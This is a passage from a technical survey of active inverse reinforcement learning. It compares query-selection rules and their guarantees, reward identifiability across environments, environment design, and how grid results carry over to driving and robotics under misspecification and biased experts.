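In the third grid, the 6×6 one with mud, water, lava and a jail, each query was answered with a whole demonstration. Action entropy selected the jail every time, which yielded no useful information. Reward-EIG and the PAC rule both found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 worlds.

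The failure of action entropy is more certain than the success of the EIG rules, because it follows from the formula. The EIG rules succeeded in 16 out of 16 worlds, but a method that fails in 17% of such worlds would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so the experiment can't rule out occasional failures.

Bajgar and colleagues included the jail as a counterexample to this rule, but the rule also got stuck on the 8×8 grid, which had no jail. It stopped making significant progress after about 50 questions because it kept returning to cells where several actions were almost equally good.

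On the 7×7 grid from the 2024 workshop paper, choosing questions by action entropy at first worked better than choosing them at random, but then levelled off, so a shorter test would have shown only the advantage. Early on, the learner knows so little that an unpredictable action usually means there is something to learn. Later, more of the remaining unpredictability comes from the expert's own randomness.

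### What the PAC-EIG guarantee is worth

Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG can't get stuck in this way. Their proof relies on the best question being guaranteed to provide a minimum amount of information until the apprentice meets the PAC standard. It assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and that the learner computes its posterior correctly.

For the 8×8 grid, with 64 states, five actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 × 10¹³ questions. A person answering one every ten seconds would need more than four million years. The comparison with an experiment is more direct for the 10×10 grid, where the bound is about 9 × 10¹² questions and the weighted rule met the same standard within 50.

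The bound is so large because the guaranteed minimum is tiny. On the 8×8 grid, the learner starts with at most about 2,000 bits of uncertainty about which actions are correct, and the proof guarantees only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per question. By comparison, the first question at the two-way junction was worth 0.47 bits. The proof allows for several unlucky conditions at once:

- The apprentice's action may be worse than the alternative by only 0.01. An expert with β = 2 who is choosing between these two actions picks the better one just 50.5% of the time.
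- The probability of such a mistake in the most doubtful state may be as low as δ/64, or 0.16%.
- The learner may not know which of the other four actions is the better one.

An ordinary grid rarely combines all of these, especially early on. The bound also depends on the method of proof. In the version that Bajgar and colleagues published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, the formula gives about 5.7 × 10¹¹ for the same grid. The revised proof made the bound 26 times larger, although the experiments stayed the same.

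The bound limits how quickly the requirement can grow. Quadrupling the number of cells multiplies the bound by 16, and halving ε multiplies it by about four. This growth is polynomial, so the bound rules out the exponential growth that would make larger grids infeasible. Bajgar and colleagues add that if the agent can reach only part of a large grid within its planning horizon, the formula can omit the unreachable cells.

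The guarantee also has two gaps in practice. First, it covers the unweighted form of PAC-EIG, but the weighted form performed best on the 10×10 grid. The journal version calls the weighted form "PAC-EIG", so a reader could easily assume that the theorem applies to it. Second, the learner keeps only a limited number of posterior samples, 250 on the 8×8 grid. If a serious mistake has a probability of 0.16%, about two in three sets of 250 independent samples would contain no sign of it, and the learner might never ask the question that the proof relies on.

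Bajgar and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first of its kind for an expert who makes mistakes. Melo and Lopes had already bounded the number of questions for a noisy expert in 2013, but for the different task of finding the right candidate on a finite list. Their bound grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 500 candidates to a million would slightly less than double it at δ = 0.1. The bound holds only if every candidate has a single optimal action in each state, which was not true of their own test worlds. They offer a modified rule for such cases, with weaker guarantees.

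### Failures and rankings

If the cause is clear, a single grid is enough to prove that a rule can fail. The jail result is one such proof, so anyone using action entropy with a Boltzmann-rational expert should expect trouble wherever actions are equally good. The two-state counterexamples to policy entropy and ActiveVaR are also valid, but they prove less, because each shows a rule choosing the worse of two questions rather than never learning. Bajgar and colleagues themselves call ActiveVaR a strong option, and it performed well on their 8×8 grid.

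A claim that one rule is better than another needs a representative set of grids, and no study has had one. In addition to the discount factor and the starting cells, at least three other things have changed the order:

- *The number of actions.* On random problems with 50 and 100 states, Melo and Lopes compared their rule with a similar one that measures disagreement among the candidates by entropy. The entropy rule fell further behind when there were 10 actions than when there were five.
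- *The number of questions.* The 2024 workshop paper also tested a rule that asks where the Q-values are most uncertain. On the jail grid, it did better than random questions at first and then worse. On the 7×7 grid, it had no advantage even at the start.
- *Computing time.* Cohn and colleagues used a driving simulation with infinitely many states, so each rule could score only a random selection of possible questions. With less than about three seconds to choose a single question, policy entropy did better than expected gain because it could examine many more candidates. With more time, expected gain did better. Their hybrid of the two, choosing from 16 candidates, matched or beat both at every time limit.

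The size of active querying's advantage over random questions depends on the grid, so a figure such as "a third as many answers" is not a reliable estimate for other settings.

The best-supported ranking of query rules applies when the agent's return depends on only a small part of the grid. In that case, rules that take this into account do better than rules that treat all cells alike. Cohn and colleagues found this with expected gain, and Bajgar and colleagues found it with weighted PAC-EIG, using different grids and experts. Neither study compared these two rules with each other.

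## Does a reward learned in one grid work in another?

Most of the experiments so far tested the apprentice in the same grid where the expert had answered the questions, so it could have copied the expert's actions without inferring a reward. The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it still applies when the walls move, so an agent with the right reward can plan a new route instead of repeating memorised actions that may no longer work. This works only if the expert's behaviour in the first grid reveals enough about the reward.

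### What one grid leaves open

Unlimited demonstrations in one grid can reveal the expert's exact policy but not the exact reward. For example, adding 1 to every reward raises the total of every policy by 10 when γ = 0.9, so the expert's choices stay the same. (This assumes that the agent acts forever. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a constant bonus favours longer routes.)

Demonstrations also give no information about cells the agent can't reach. A corner sealed off by walls could contain lava or a second goal, and the expert would behave the same way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a less obvious case, in which the agent can never return to its starting cell. Raising the rewards of all actions in that cell by the same amount doesn't change the expert's behavior, because the agent leaves at once whatever it does.

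The largest source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which EPIC and STARC ignore by design. For a potential Φ, the shaped reward is

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

The gains and losses along a route cancel, except for −Φ of the starting cell, which is the same for every route.

Cao and colleagues proved that if the learner knows a noisy expert's policy in every cell, this is the only ambiguity left. (It includes constants, since a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to every reward when γ = 0.9.) Their expert maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy. This gives Boltzmann probabilities with β = 1/λ, except that the Q-values allow for the expert's own future randomness. For any such policy π and any function *v* that gives each cell a value, exactly one reward function produces both:

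$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

The policy doesn't determine *v*, and lowering *v* by Φ gives the shaping formula above. Counting unknowns shows the same thing: a grid with 100 cells and four actions has 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only three independent probabilities per cell, or 300 numbers, so 100 unknowns remain. The behavior of an expert who never errs reveals even less about the rewards, and can't settle, for example, whether the mud penalty is 20 or 90.

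### How a wall exposes the error

Consider three cells in a row, A, B and C. The agent moves left or right and stays put if it hits an edge or a wall. The true reward is 1 for each step spent staying at A, 2 for each step spent staying at C, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, an agent at B can earn 9 by going left or 18 by going right. If Φ is 10 at C and 0 elsewhere, shaping changes the rewards as follows:

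| Cell and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, left (stays) | 1 | 1 |
| A, right | 0 | 0 |
| B, left | 0 | 0 |
| B, right | 0 | 9 |
| C, left | 0 | −10 |
| C, right (stays) | 2 | 1 |

Under the shaped reward, going left from B still earns 9. Going right earns 9 at once and then 1 per step, which is again worth 18. No demonstration in this grid can show which column is the true one.

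Suppose someone builds a wall between B and C. The best action at B is now "left", which is worth 9. But the shaped reward still gives 9 for choosing "right" at B, even though the agent stays in place. An agent trained on this reward pushes against the wall forever. Its predicted total reward is 90, but its true total is 0.

The problem arises because the learner attached the bonus to an action, and a reward defined on cells and actions has the old grid's dynamics built into it. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment if the bonus depends on where the agent actually lands. Such a bonus would be zero when the agent hits the wall.

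One remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the cell, as it does in most terrain grids. Cao and colleagues show that, in grids without movement noise, one noisy policy then determines the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of linked cells connect the whole grid. Two cells are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same cell.

An expert's behaviour doesn't identify the reward on a chessboard where every move leads to a neighbouring square of the other colour. When γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from that of every black one would change no decision. If the agent can also bump into the edge and stay put, moves no longer always switch colour, and the reward becomes identifiable. Identifying it still requires the expert's exact action probabilities in every cell, which a few demonstrations can't provide.

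### Two environments instead of one

The expert's behaviour in a second environment can settle what the first leaves open. Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward but sufficiently different dynamics, or different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. Their definition of "sufficiently different" is hard to check, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation:

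$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *T*¹ₐ is the table of transition probabilities for action *a* in the first environment, and *T*²ₐ is the same table for the second. Each environment leaves one unknown value per cell, so there are 2|*S*| unknowns. The reward must be the same in both environments, which gives one equation for every cell and action. The rank is the number of independent equations, and it is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant remains undetermined.

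The three-cell example needs a rank of 5, but the open grid and the grid with a wall between B and C together give only 4. They rule out the shaped reward in the table, because the expert in the walled grid goes left from B. But a potential that is equal at B and C and different at A remains possible, because the border between A and B is open in both grids. Adding a wall at that border to the walled grid raises the rank to 5. In the resulting grid, no action moves the agent, so a noisy expert's choices depend only on immediate rewards.

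Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on two versions of a 10×10 grid, one with a 40% chance of a random move and the other with a 20% chance. The condition held, and they recovered the true reward up to a constant. They also recovered it when they kept the noise fixed and changed only the discount factor.

A learner can sometimes transfer a reward without fully identifying it. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward compatible with two environments gives the best policy in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. For example, a reward learned from the open grid and the grid with one wall transfers to a grid with a one-way door between B and C. The remaining potentials have the same value at B and C, so the door makes no difference.

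They also found a case where the reward can't be identified. In their windy gridworld, the state includes the direction of the wind, which pushes the agent. The agent can't affect the wind, so a bonus for every step with a north wind would not change its decisions, and the learner can't tell whether such a bonus exists, however many experts it watches. But after watching experts under four different wind distributions, the learner could find the best policy for any other distribution. The researchers conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

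### When the demonstrations are limited

These theorems assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the rank condition can be useless without this assumption. They constructed two environments with the same two states, one of which gives a reward of 1. The agent's actions have no effect in the first environment, and one action has a tiny effect in the second. This difference satisfies the rank condition, yet the true reward with its sign reversed explains both experts almost perfectly. In an environment where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward would tend to leave the rewarding state.

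They replaced the yes-or-no condition with an angle. The harmless changes to the reward in one environment form a flat surface in the space of all reward functions. The angle θ between two environments' surfaces, setting aside the constant they always share, measures how differently the environments test the reward. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, its regret in any new environment is at most

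$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where *c* depends on the task. If θ is already small, making it ten times smaller raises the bound about a hundredfold. For a single expert, they proved that the reward transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics.

The bound's constants are too large for it to be a practical forecast. With the usual entropy bonus, four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. In the windy gridworld experiment, one expert acted under a north wind and the other under an east wind. As predicted, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind when the first two winds were stronger. Each expert gave between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, far more than anyone could ask of a person.

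### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

A learner that can choose the environment may need far fewer. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the one where the apprentice would currently do worst, even with the best policy available to it:

$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\mid D}\big[V^*_{r,T} - V^{\pi}_{r,T}\big]$$

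For each available environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its posterior. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that regret is highest. If the highest regret is zero, the posterior's average reward gives an optimal policy in every environment, so the learner can stop.

The mud example shows why this works. The prior is still uniform from −100 to 0 and the expert still never errs, but the learner can now use walls to lengthen the detour. With a detour of five moves, the lowest expected regret is 1.6. It rises to 5.0 with seven moves and 11.6 with eleven, then falls to 8.4 with thirteen, because the direct route is then more often correct. The learner therefore chooses eleven moves. The expert's choice of route then shows whether the mud penalty is above or below about 52, which cuts the range almost in half.

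Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the rule on a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. The learner could move the obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in a fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to visit the others. Random obstacles didn't reveal all the goals either.

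They also tried a version for larger problems, based on adversarial IRL, in a continuous maze and three simulated robot tasks. They gave every method 50 demonstrations and tested the learned rewards in unseen variations, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Choosing environments by regret beat choosing them at random in the maze (71 to 53) and on a swimming robot (69 to 53), but random choice was slightly ahead on the other two robots. Both methods beat learning from a single environment on all four tasks, so using several environments helped more consistently than choosing them by regret.

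### An information-gain rule

Villin and colleagues start from how strongly the expert's behaviour in an environment would respond to a change in the reward. If some change would alter the behaviour a lot, a few demonstrations there reveal that part of the reward. A matrix *H_P* records this sensitivity for environment *P*, and *H_k* is the sum of these matrices over the *k* demonstrations so far. The learner scores each environment by

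$$g_k(P) = \max_{u}\frac{u^\top H_P\,u}{u^\top H_k\,u},$$

where *u* ranges over the possible changes to the reward that at least one available environment can reveal. The score is high if the environment offers a lot of information about something the learner knows little about. Suppose the learner has 4 units of information about mud and 0.1 about lava. A maze that offers 1 unit about mud scores 0.25, while one that offers only 0.05 about lava scores 0.5, so the learner chooses the second maze.

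The sensitivities depend on the true reward, so the learner has to calculate them from its current estimate, which is unreliable at first. Villin and colleagues therefore use two phases. The learner first cycles through the available environments, and then it repeatedly picks the one with the highest score. (In most experiments they used a variant that combines the information in all directions instead of taking the maximum.)

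After the first phase, the worst regret over the available environments provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. Cycling through them has a weaker guarantee when there are many, because it may keep returning to environments that provide no new information.

### Mazes and unseen dynamics

Villin and colleagues generated sets of 100 mazes, each a 7×7 grid. All the mazes in a set had the same starting cell and the same three goals, where the expert earned a reward for waiting. They repeated the experiment 20 times and measured the worst regret over the 100 mazes. With active choice from the first demonstration, 20 demonstrations gave the same worst regret as 100 did with cycling. The two-phase version, which used about a third of its demonstrations for cycling, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

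The proof covers the two-phase version, but the version without a warm-up did better. The theory also doesn't fully explain the advantage over cycling. The guarantee for active choice is better only if there are more environments than independent parts of the reward to learn. These mazes have 49 × 5 = 245 unknown rewards, and by Cao and colleagues' count, one open maze can reveal at least 196 independent parts, so 100 mazes are too few for the guarantee to be better.

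The learner often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. Villin and colleagues explain why such mazes can be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes yield no information. If the reachable area is open, a noisy expert with nothing to gain wanders at random. This shows that the reward is the same everywhere the expert can go, which rules out many possible goals at once. In Bajgar and colleagues' jail, by contrast, random behaviour ruled out nothing.

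This finding depends heavily on the simulated expert. A person in an unsolvable maze might search every corridor or stop, and a learner that assumes random wandering could mistake either behavior for a preference.

In a separate experiment, Villin and colleagues controlled how much the environments differed, using sets of 10 random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. When all 10 environments revealed the same information about the reward, choosing between them did not help, and even copying the expert's actions remained competitive. Active choice helped most when the environments differed unevenly. The learner then concentrated on environments that were either typical of the set or very unlike the rest.

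After 100 demonstrations, they tested the methods on 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Trained on an evenly varied set | Trained on an unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling | 3.15 | 19.59 |
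| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Learning a reward from demonstrations in only one environment transferred worse than copying actions, the opposite of what the usual argument for IRL predicts. The set of available environments mattered more than the method of choosing between them. On the uneven sets, active choice reduced the worst regret by about a third compared with cycling through the environments, but cycling through an even set did four times better than active choice on an uneven one. The labels "even" and "uneven" are loose, however, because Villin and colleagues aimed for an angle of 45 degrees between the environments in the even sets, but the average was under 2 degrees.

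In their theory, the bound on regret in a new environment has one part that shrinks with more demonstrations and another that stays the same. The fixed part comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no available environment reveals, so better questions can't reduce it. For example, if every training maze seals off the same corner, the learner can't find out whether that corner contains lava, however many demonstrations it requests. Finding out requires adding a maze where the corner is open.

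If the learner's model of the expert is wrong, it adds another error that more demonstrations can't remove. In these experiments, the learner was given the expert's exact level of randomness.

### Testing on new layouts

A test in the training grid can't detect any of these errors, so researchers need to change the layout after learning. Objectworld's transfer test does this for learned rewards. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) measured how well an agent can score on standard benchmarks by reusing the expert's recorded actions. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, they recorded the actions from one successful expert episode and replayed them unchanged in 100 new episodes. The average score was −104.87, above the −110 that counts as solving the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that copied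 the expert's action from the most similar recorded state scored 3,530, compared with the expert's 3,536.

The *Labyrinth* benchmark generates separate mazes for training, validation and testing, and checks that no layout appears twice. Six imitation methods were trained on images of 100 mazes, each 5×5, with the start and goal always in the same corners. Their success rates on the training mazes ranged from 4% to 75%, but none exceeded 5% on 100 unseen test mazes. One method solved 21% of the validation mazes but only 5% of the test mazes, so its validation score alone would have overstated how well it generalizes.

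Part of the failure came from training. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action for each image, initially solved 2% of the test mazes. Training it ten times longer raised this to 34%, and a larger network raised it to 53%. Both versions solved every training maze, so their training scores did not reveal the large difference in how well they handled new walls.

Labyrinth tests route-finding rather than reward ambiguity. The goal is visible in every image, and Gavenski and Rodrigues note that a simple search algorithm can solve any of the mazes. An agent that had inferred "reach the goal" and could plan exactly would pass easily. The networks failed because they had to work out a route from an image without a planner. An agent with a learned reward but no exact planner has the same problem, and its reward may also be wrong.

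## What do grids leave out of driving and robotics?

A car or a robot arm lacks an exact planner, as did the networks that failed on Labyrinth. It also lacks other things that grid experiments usually give the learner: a correct model of the dynamics, an expert who chooses actions by the formula the learner assumes, the right list of features, and an answer to any question the learner asks. A method's success on a grid may depend on any of these. Researchers can test for some of these dependencies in grid experiments by removing one at a time.

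### From 64 cells to 64 million states

An 8×8 grid has 64 states. A simple description of a car's situation needs six numbers: its position along and across the road, its heading, its speed, and the distance and speed of the car ahead. Cutting each number into 20 bins gives 20⁶ = 64 million states, a million times as many as the grid. These bins are still coarse, since dividing 100 metres of road into 20 makes each bin five metres long, which is longer than most cars. Halving the width of every bin would raise the total to about four billion states.

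A computer can still plan once in a problem of this size. With five actions, the table of Q-values holds 320 million numbers and takes up about 2.6 gigabytes. A hundred sweeps take about half a minute on a machine that makes a billion updates per second. But a Bayesian learner needs to plan again and again, and many of its computations become impractical:

- The modest experiment described earlier, with five million planning problems, would take about five years.
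- Bajgar and colleagues kept 250 posterior samples on their 8×8 grid. Storing a table of Q-values for each would now take 640 gigabytes.
- Choosing a single question by expected gain would take more than 300 years.
- If every state had its own unknown reward, the posterior would cover 64 million unknowns.

The usual remedies are to estimate Q-values with a neural network, describe rewards with a few features, and score only a random selection of questions. Each introduces errors absent from a small grid, and a query rule that works best with exact Q-values may be the most sensitive to errors in them. Researchers can study this on a grid by giving the learner an approximate planner and comparing its choices with those it makes with an exact planner. Bajgar and colleagues designed their 2025 rules to extend to continuous spaces but tested them only on finite ones.

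A single action matters less in continuous control than on a grid, because a driver adjusts the wheel many times a second. If steering the wrong way for a second loses 1 unit of reward, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2 who chooses between two directions once a second is right 88% of the time. If the same expert chooses ten times a second, each mistake loses only about 0.1, and the expert is right just 55% of the time. The value of β that fits a driver therefore depends on the time step, even if the driver's skill stays the same.

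### Exploring unknown dynamics

An expert's advice depends on how hard a goal is to reach as well as how desirable it is. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an agent at a crossing of four paths, each leading to a different object. The expert would rather have the treasure than the carrot, but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is so hard to reach. A learner that assumed all the paths were equally easy would wrongly conclude that the expert preferred the carrot to the treasure.

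Their algorithm, *AceIRL*, learns the dynamics and the expert's policy together. It can't ask about a distant state until it has travelled there. As it moves, it records where each action leads and what the expert would do. It then calculates how far its estimate of each reward could be from the truth:

$$C_h(s,a) = (H-h)\,R_{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n}}\right)$$

Here *H* is the length of an episode, *h* is the time step, *R*max is the largest possible reward, and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried action *a* in state *s* at step *h*. The term ℓ grows slowly with *n*, so trying the action four times as often roughly halves the uncertainty.

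A simple "greedy" version treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. The full version instead predicts how much uncertainty a route would remove, and concentrates on policies that could still be optimal. Both versions come with a guarantee. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples they need is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2 |S||A|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

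which matches the guarantee for sampling every state and action equally in a simulator that lets the learner jump anywhere. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this bound by 32.

Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst possible. The averages are over 50 runs:

| Environment | Jumping to any state | Random exploration | Greedy AceIRL | Full AceIRL |
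|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Random problems | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

On Four Paths, a version of the example above, the full algorithm revised its exploration plan every 50 episodes and needed far fewer samples than random exploration, but nearly six times as many as the learner that could jump. Each sample includes a recommendation from the expert, so a person answering every ten seconds would need about 30 hours. When the algorithm revised its plan every 200 episodes instead, it needed 16,160 samples, almost as many as random exploration.

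On the gridworld, AceIRL had no advantage over random exploration. Its uncertainty formula may explain why, since the uncertainty stays at its maximum until the agent has tried the same action in the same cell at the same time step well over 100 times. If the experiment used the formula as written, 48 samples were too few for the uncertainty to guide exploration at all.

AceIRL shows that researchers can drop the assumption of known dynamics in a small environment. Its tests still relied on a simulated expert that never made mistakes.

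### When the learner's model is slightly wrong

Dynamics estimated from samples are never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that if the learner's transition probabilities or discount factor differ at all from those that produced the expert's behaviour, the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. STARC distance runs from 0 to 1, and they describe 0.5 as very large. The result holds even if the learner observes the expert's entire policy.

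For example, in the row of three cells A, B and C, staying at A earns 1 per step and staying at C earns 2. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 100 at A makes the agent gain 90 for moving from B to A, lose 9 for each step it stays there, and lose 100 for leaving. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can't distinguish this reward from the true one, because an expert who never errs heads for C under both.

If the expert's discount factor is really 0.89, an agent using the shaped reward and this discount factor assigns a value of 17.2 to going left from B and 16.2 to going right. So it goes to A and stays there, earning half the true reward available at C.

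The error comes from very large rewards that almost cancel. A prior that favours small rewards, or a rule that rewards depend only on the cell, would exclude this example. Skalse and Abate suggest that such restrictions might help, but only if the true reward satisfies them.

In the same analysis, a wrong β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward, not the ranking of policies. This assumes that the learner can rescale every reward. It can't in Bajgar and colleagues' terrain grid, because it is given the goal's reward of +100.

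For example, suppose the mud in the eight-cell world has a reward of −40 and the expert has β = 0.1. A learner that assumes β = 0.2 and sees unlimited choices between "up" and "right" at the start infers a mud reward of −29. It still takes the correct route, because both rewards are below the break-even point of −17.9. In the grid with the seven-move detour, the break-even point is −31.6, so the learner would walk through the mud when it should go around.

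Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found a bad case. With continuous actions, an expert can differ very slightly from the learner's model and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. But they had to construct this expert artificially, by placing the deviations at exactly the actions in the data. They then proved that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error is at most proportional to the difference between the two policies:

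$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ\* is the true set of reward parameters and θ̃ is the inferred set, while π\* is the expert's real policy and π̃ is the assumed one. *D*KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and *c* depends on the smoothness condition. Roughly, the condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

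Tests of the prediction used three gridworlds with a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction, where only the value of the goal was unknown. Some simulated experts underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted, but small departures from the learner's model produced only small errors in the reward.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game in which the position of the landing pad had to be inferred. Ten people also played a version with simplified controls, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as Hong and colleagues changed the assumed policy from near-optimal play to an imitation of how these people played.

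The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every transition, so large rewards can almost cancel. This couldn't happen in Hong and colleagues' tests, which each had one unknown number. A terrain grid with three unknown penalties is closer to those tests, so good results on it are weak evidence about how a learner with a very flexible reward model would perform.

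### Experts with biases

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of expert behaviour are wrong in most applications. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that a person could follow it perfectly only by estimating the value of every action perfectly.

A grid experiment can include experts who don't behave as the model assumes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated 12 experts on random 14×14 grids. One was optimal, and five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence about where a move would lead, or a tendency to give in to nearby temptations. The other six were noisy versions of these, choosing actions with Boltzmann probabilities.

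Shah and colleagues then asked whether a neural network could learn how the expert plans. This is impossible without further assumptions, because an expert who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative. Behaviour alone therefore can't separate the goal from the method of pursuing it. They tried two solutions: training the network on 7,000 examples that included the expert's reward, and starting with a network trained to plan well, then adjusting it to fit the expert's behaviour.

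The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward:

| How the learner models the expert | All 12 experts | Optimal expert | Boltzmann expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network trained on examples with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 86% | 89% | 91% |
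| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 72% | 98% | 9% |

Learning how the expert plans gave the best average, but it took 8,000 examples, each a complete policy. It also required a network, which planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. For the experts with a bias but no noise, the exact planner did better than either adaptive network, even though its model of the expert was wrong. With the overconfident expert, for example, the exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, while the networks earned 82% and 87%.

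These grids probably make an expert's biases look less harmful than they are. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner could do well by identifying the best square, going there and staying. An expert who reached that square by a foolish route would therefore still reveal most of what mattered, but driving has no such square. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested no real people, so their experts had only the biases they had thought to include.

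### What the expert saw

On a grid, the expert and the learner see the same state. A human driver may brake for a child the car's cameras missed, and a learner with only the camera record would see no reason for the braking.

In a medical example from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026), doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. Under ordinary IRL, B appears to be better and doctors appear to choose wrongly a quarter of the time. With β = 2, the Boltzmann formula would put B's advantage at about 0.55 for every patient, although B could be much better for some and much worse for others.

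Their method first finds the reward function that best explains the recorded data. It then keeps that function fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments for each patient or episode that would make the expert's actions look near-optimal. Large adjustments suggest that important information may be missing, but they don't show what it was. The method also assumes that the expert acted well, so it would attribute doctors' actual mistakes to missing data.

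A researcher can easily reproduce this on a grid by letting the expert see whether the mud is wet or dry and hiding that from the learner. A learner that then reports high confidence in a single average penalty for mud fails the test.

### The prior and the list of features

Bajgar and colleagues drew the random rewards in their 8×8 and 10×10 grids from the same distribution that the learner used as its prior. This is a good test of the computation because, if the learner's model of the expert is also correct, its exact posterior must be calibrated, so any miscalibration comes from a poor approximation. But it doesn't test what happens when the prior is wrong. If the prior for mud's reward runs from −100 to 0 and the true value is −150, the learner can't infer the true value however many questions it asks.

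A missing feature is harder to notice. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced a gridworld called Lavaland to study this problem. The designer writes a reward function for a training grid with grass, dirt and a target. The agent then acts in a grid that also contains lava, which the designer never considered. An agent that takes the written reward literally has no reason to avoid the lava.

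Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{true return in the training grid})$$

The return is what an agent earns by following the written reward. The training grid had no lava, so the lava's true reward could not affect this return, and the learner remains as uncertain about lava as it was under the prior.

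The agent still has to plan cautiously. Suppose lava replaces the mud in the eight-cell world, and its reward could be anything from −100 to 100. The average is 0, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the direct route, which has an expected return of 80.1. An agent that plans for the worst case goes around, because the detour returns 62.2 and the direct route could return −19.9. If the lava turns out to be harmless, the detour returns 17.9 less than the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that cautious planning helped the agent avoid lava that a literal agent would cross.

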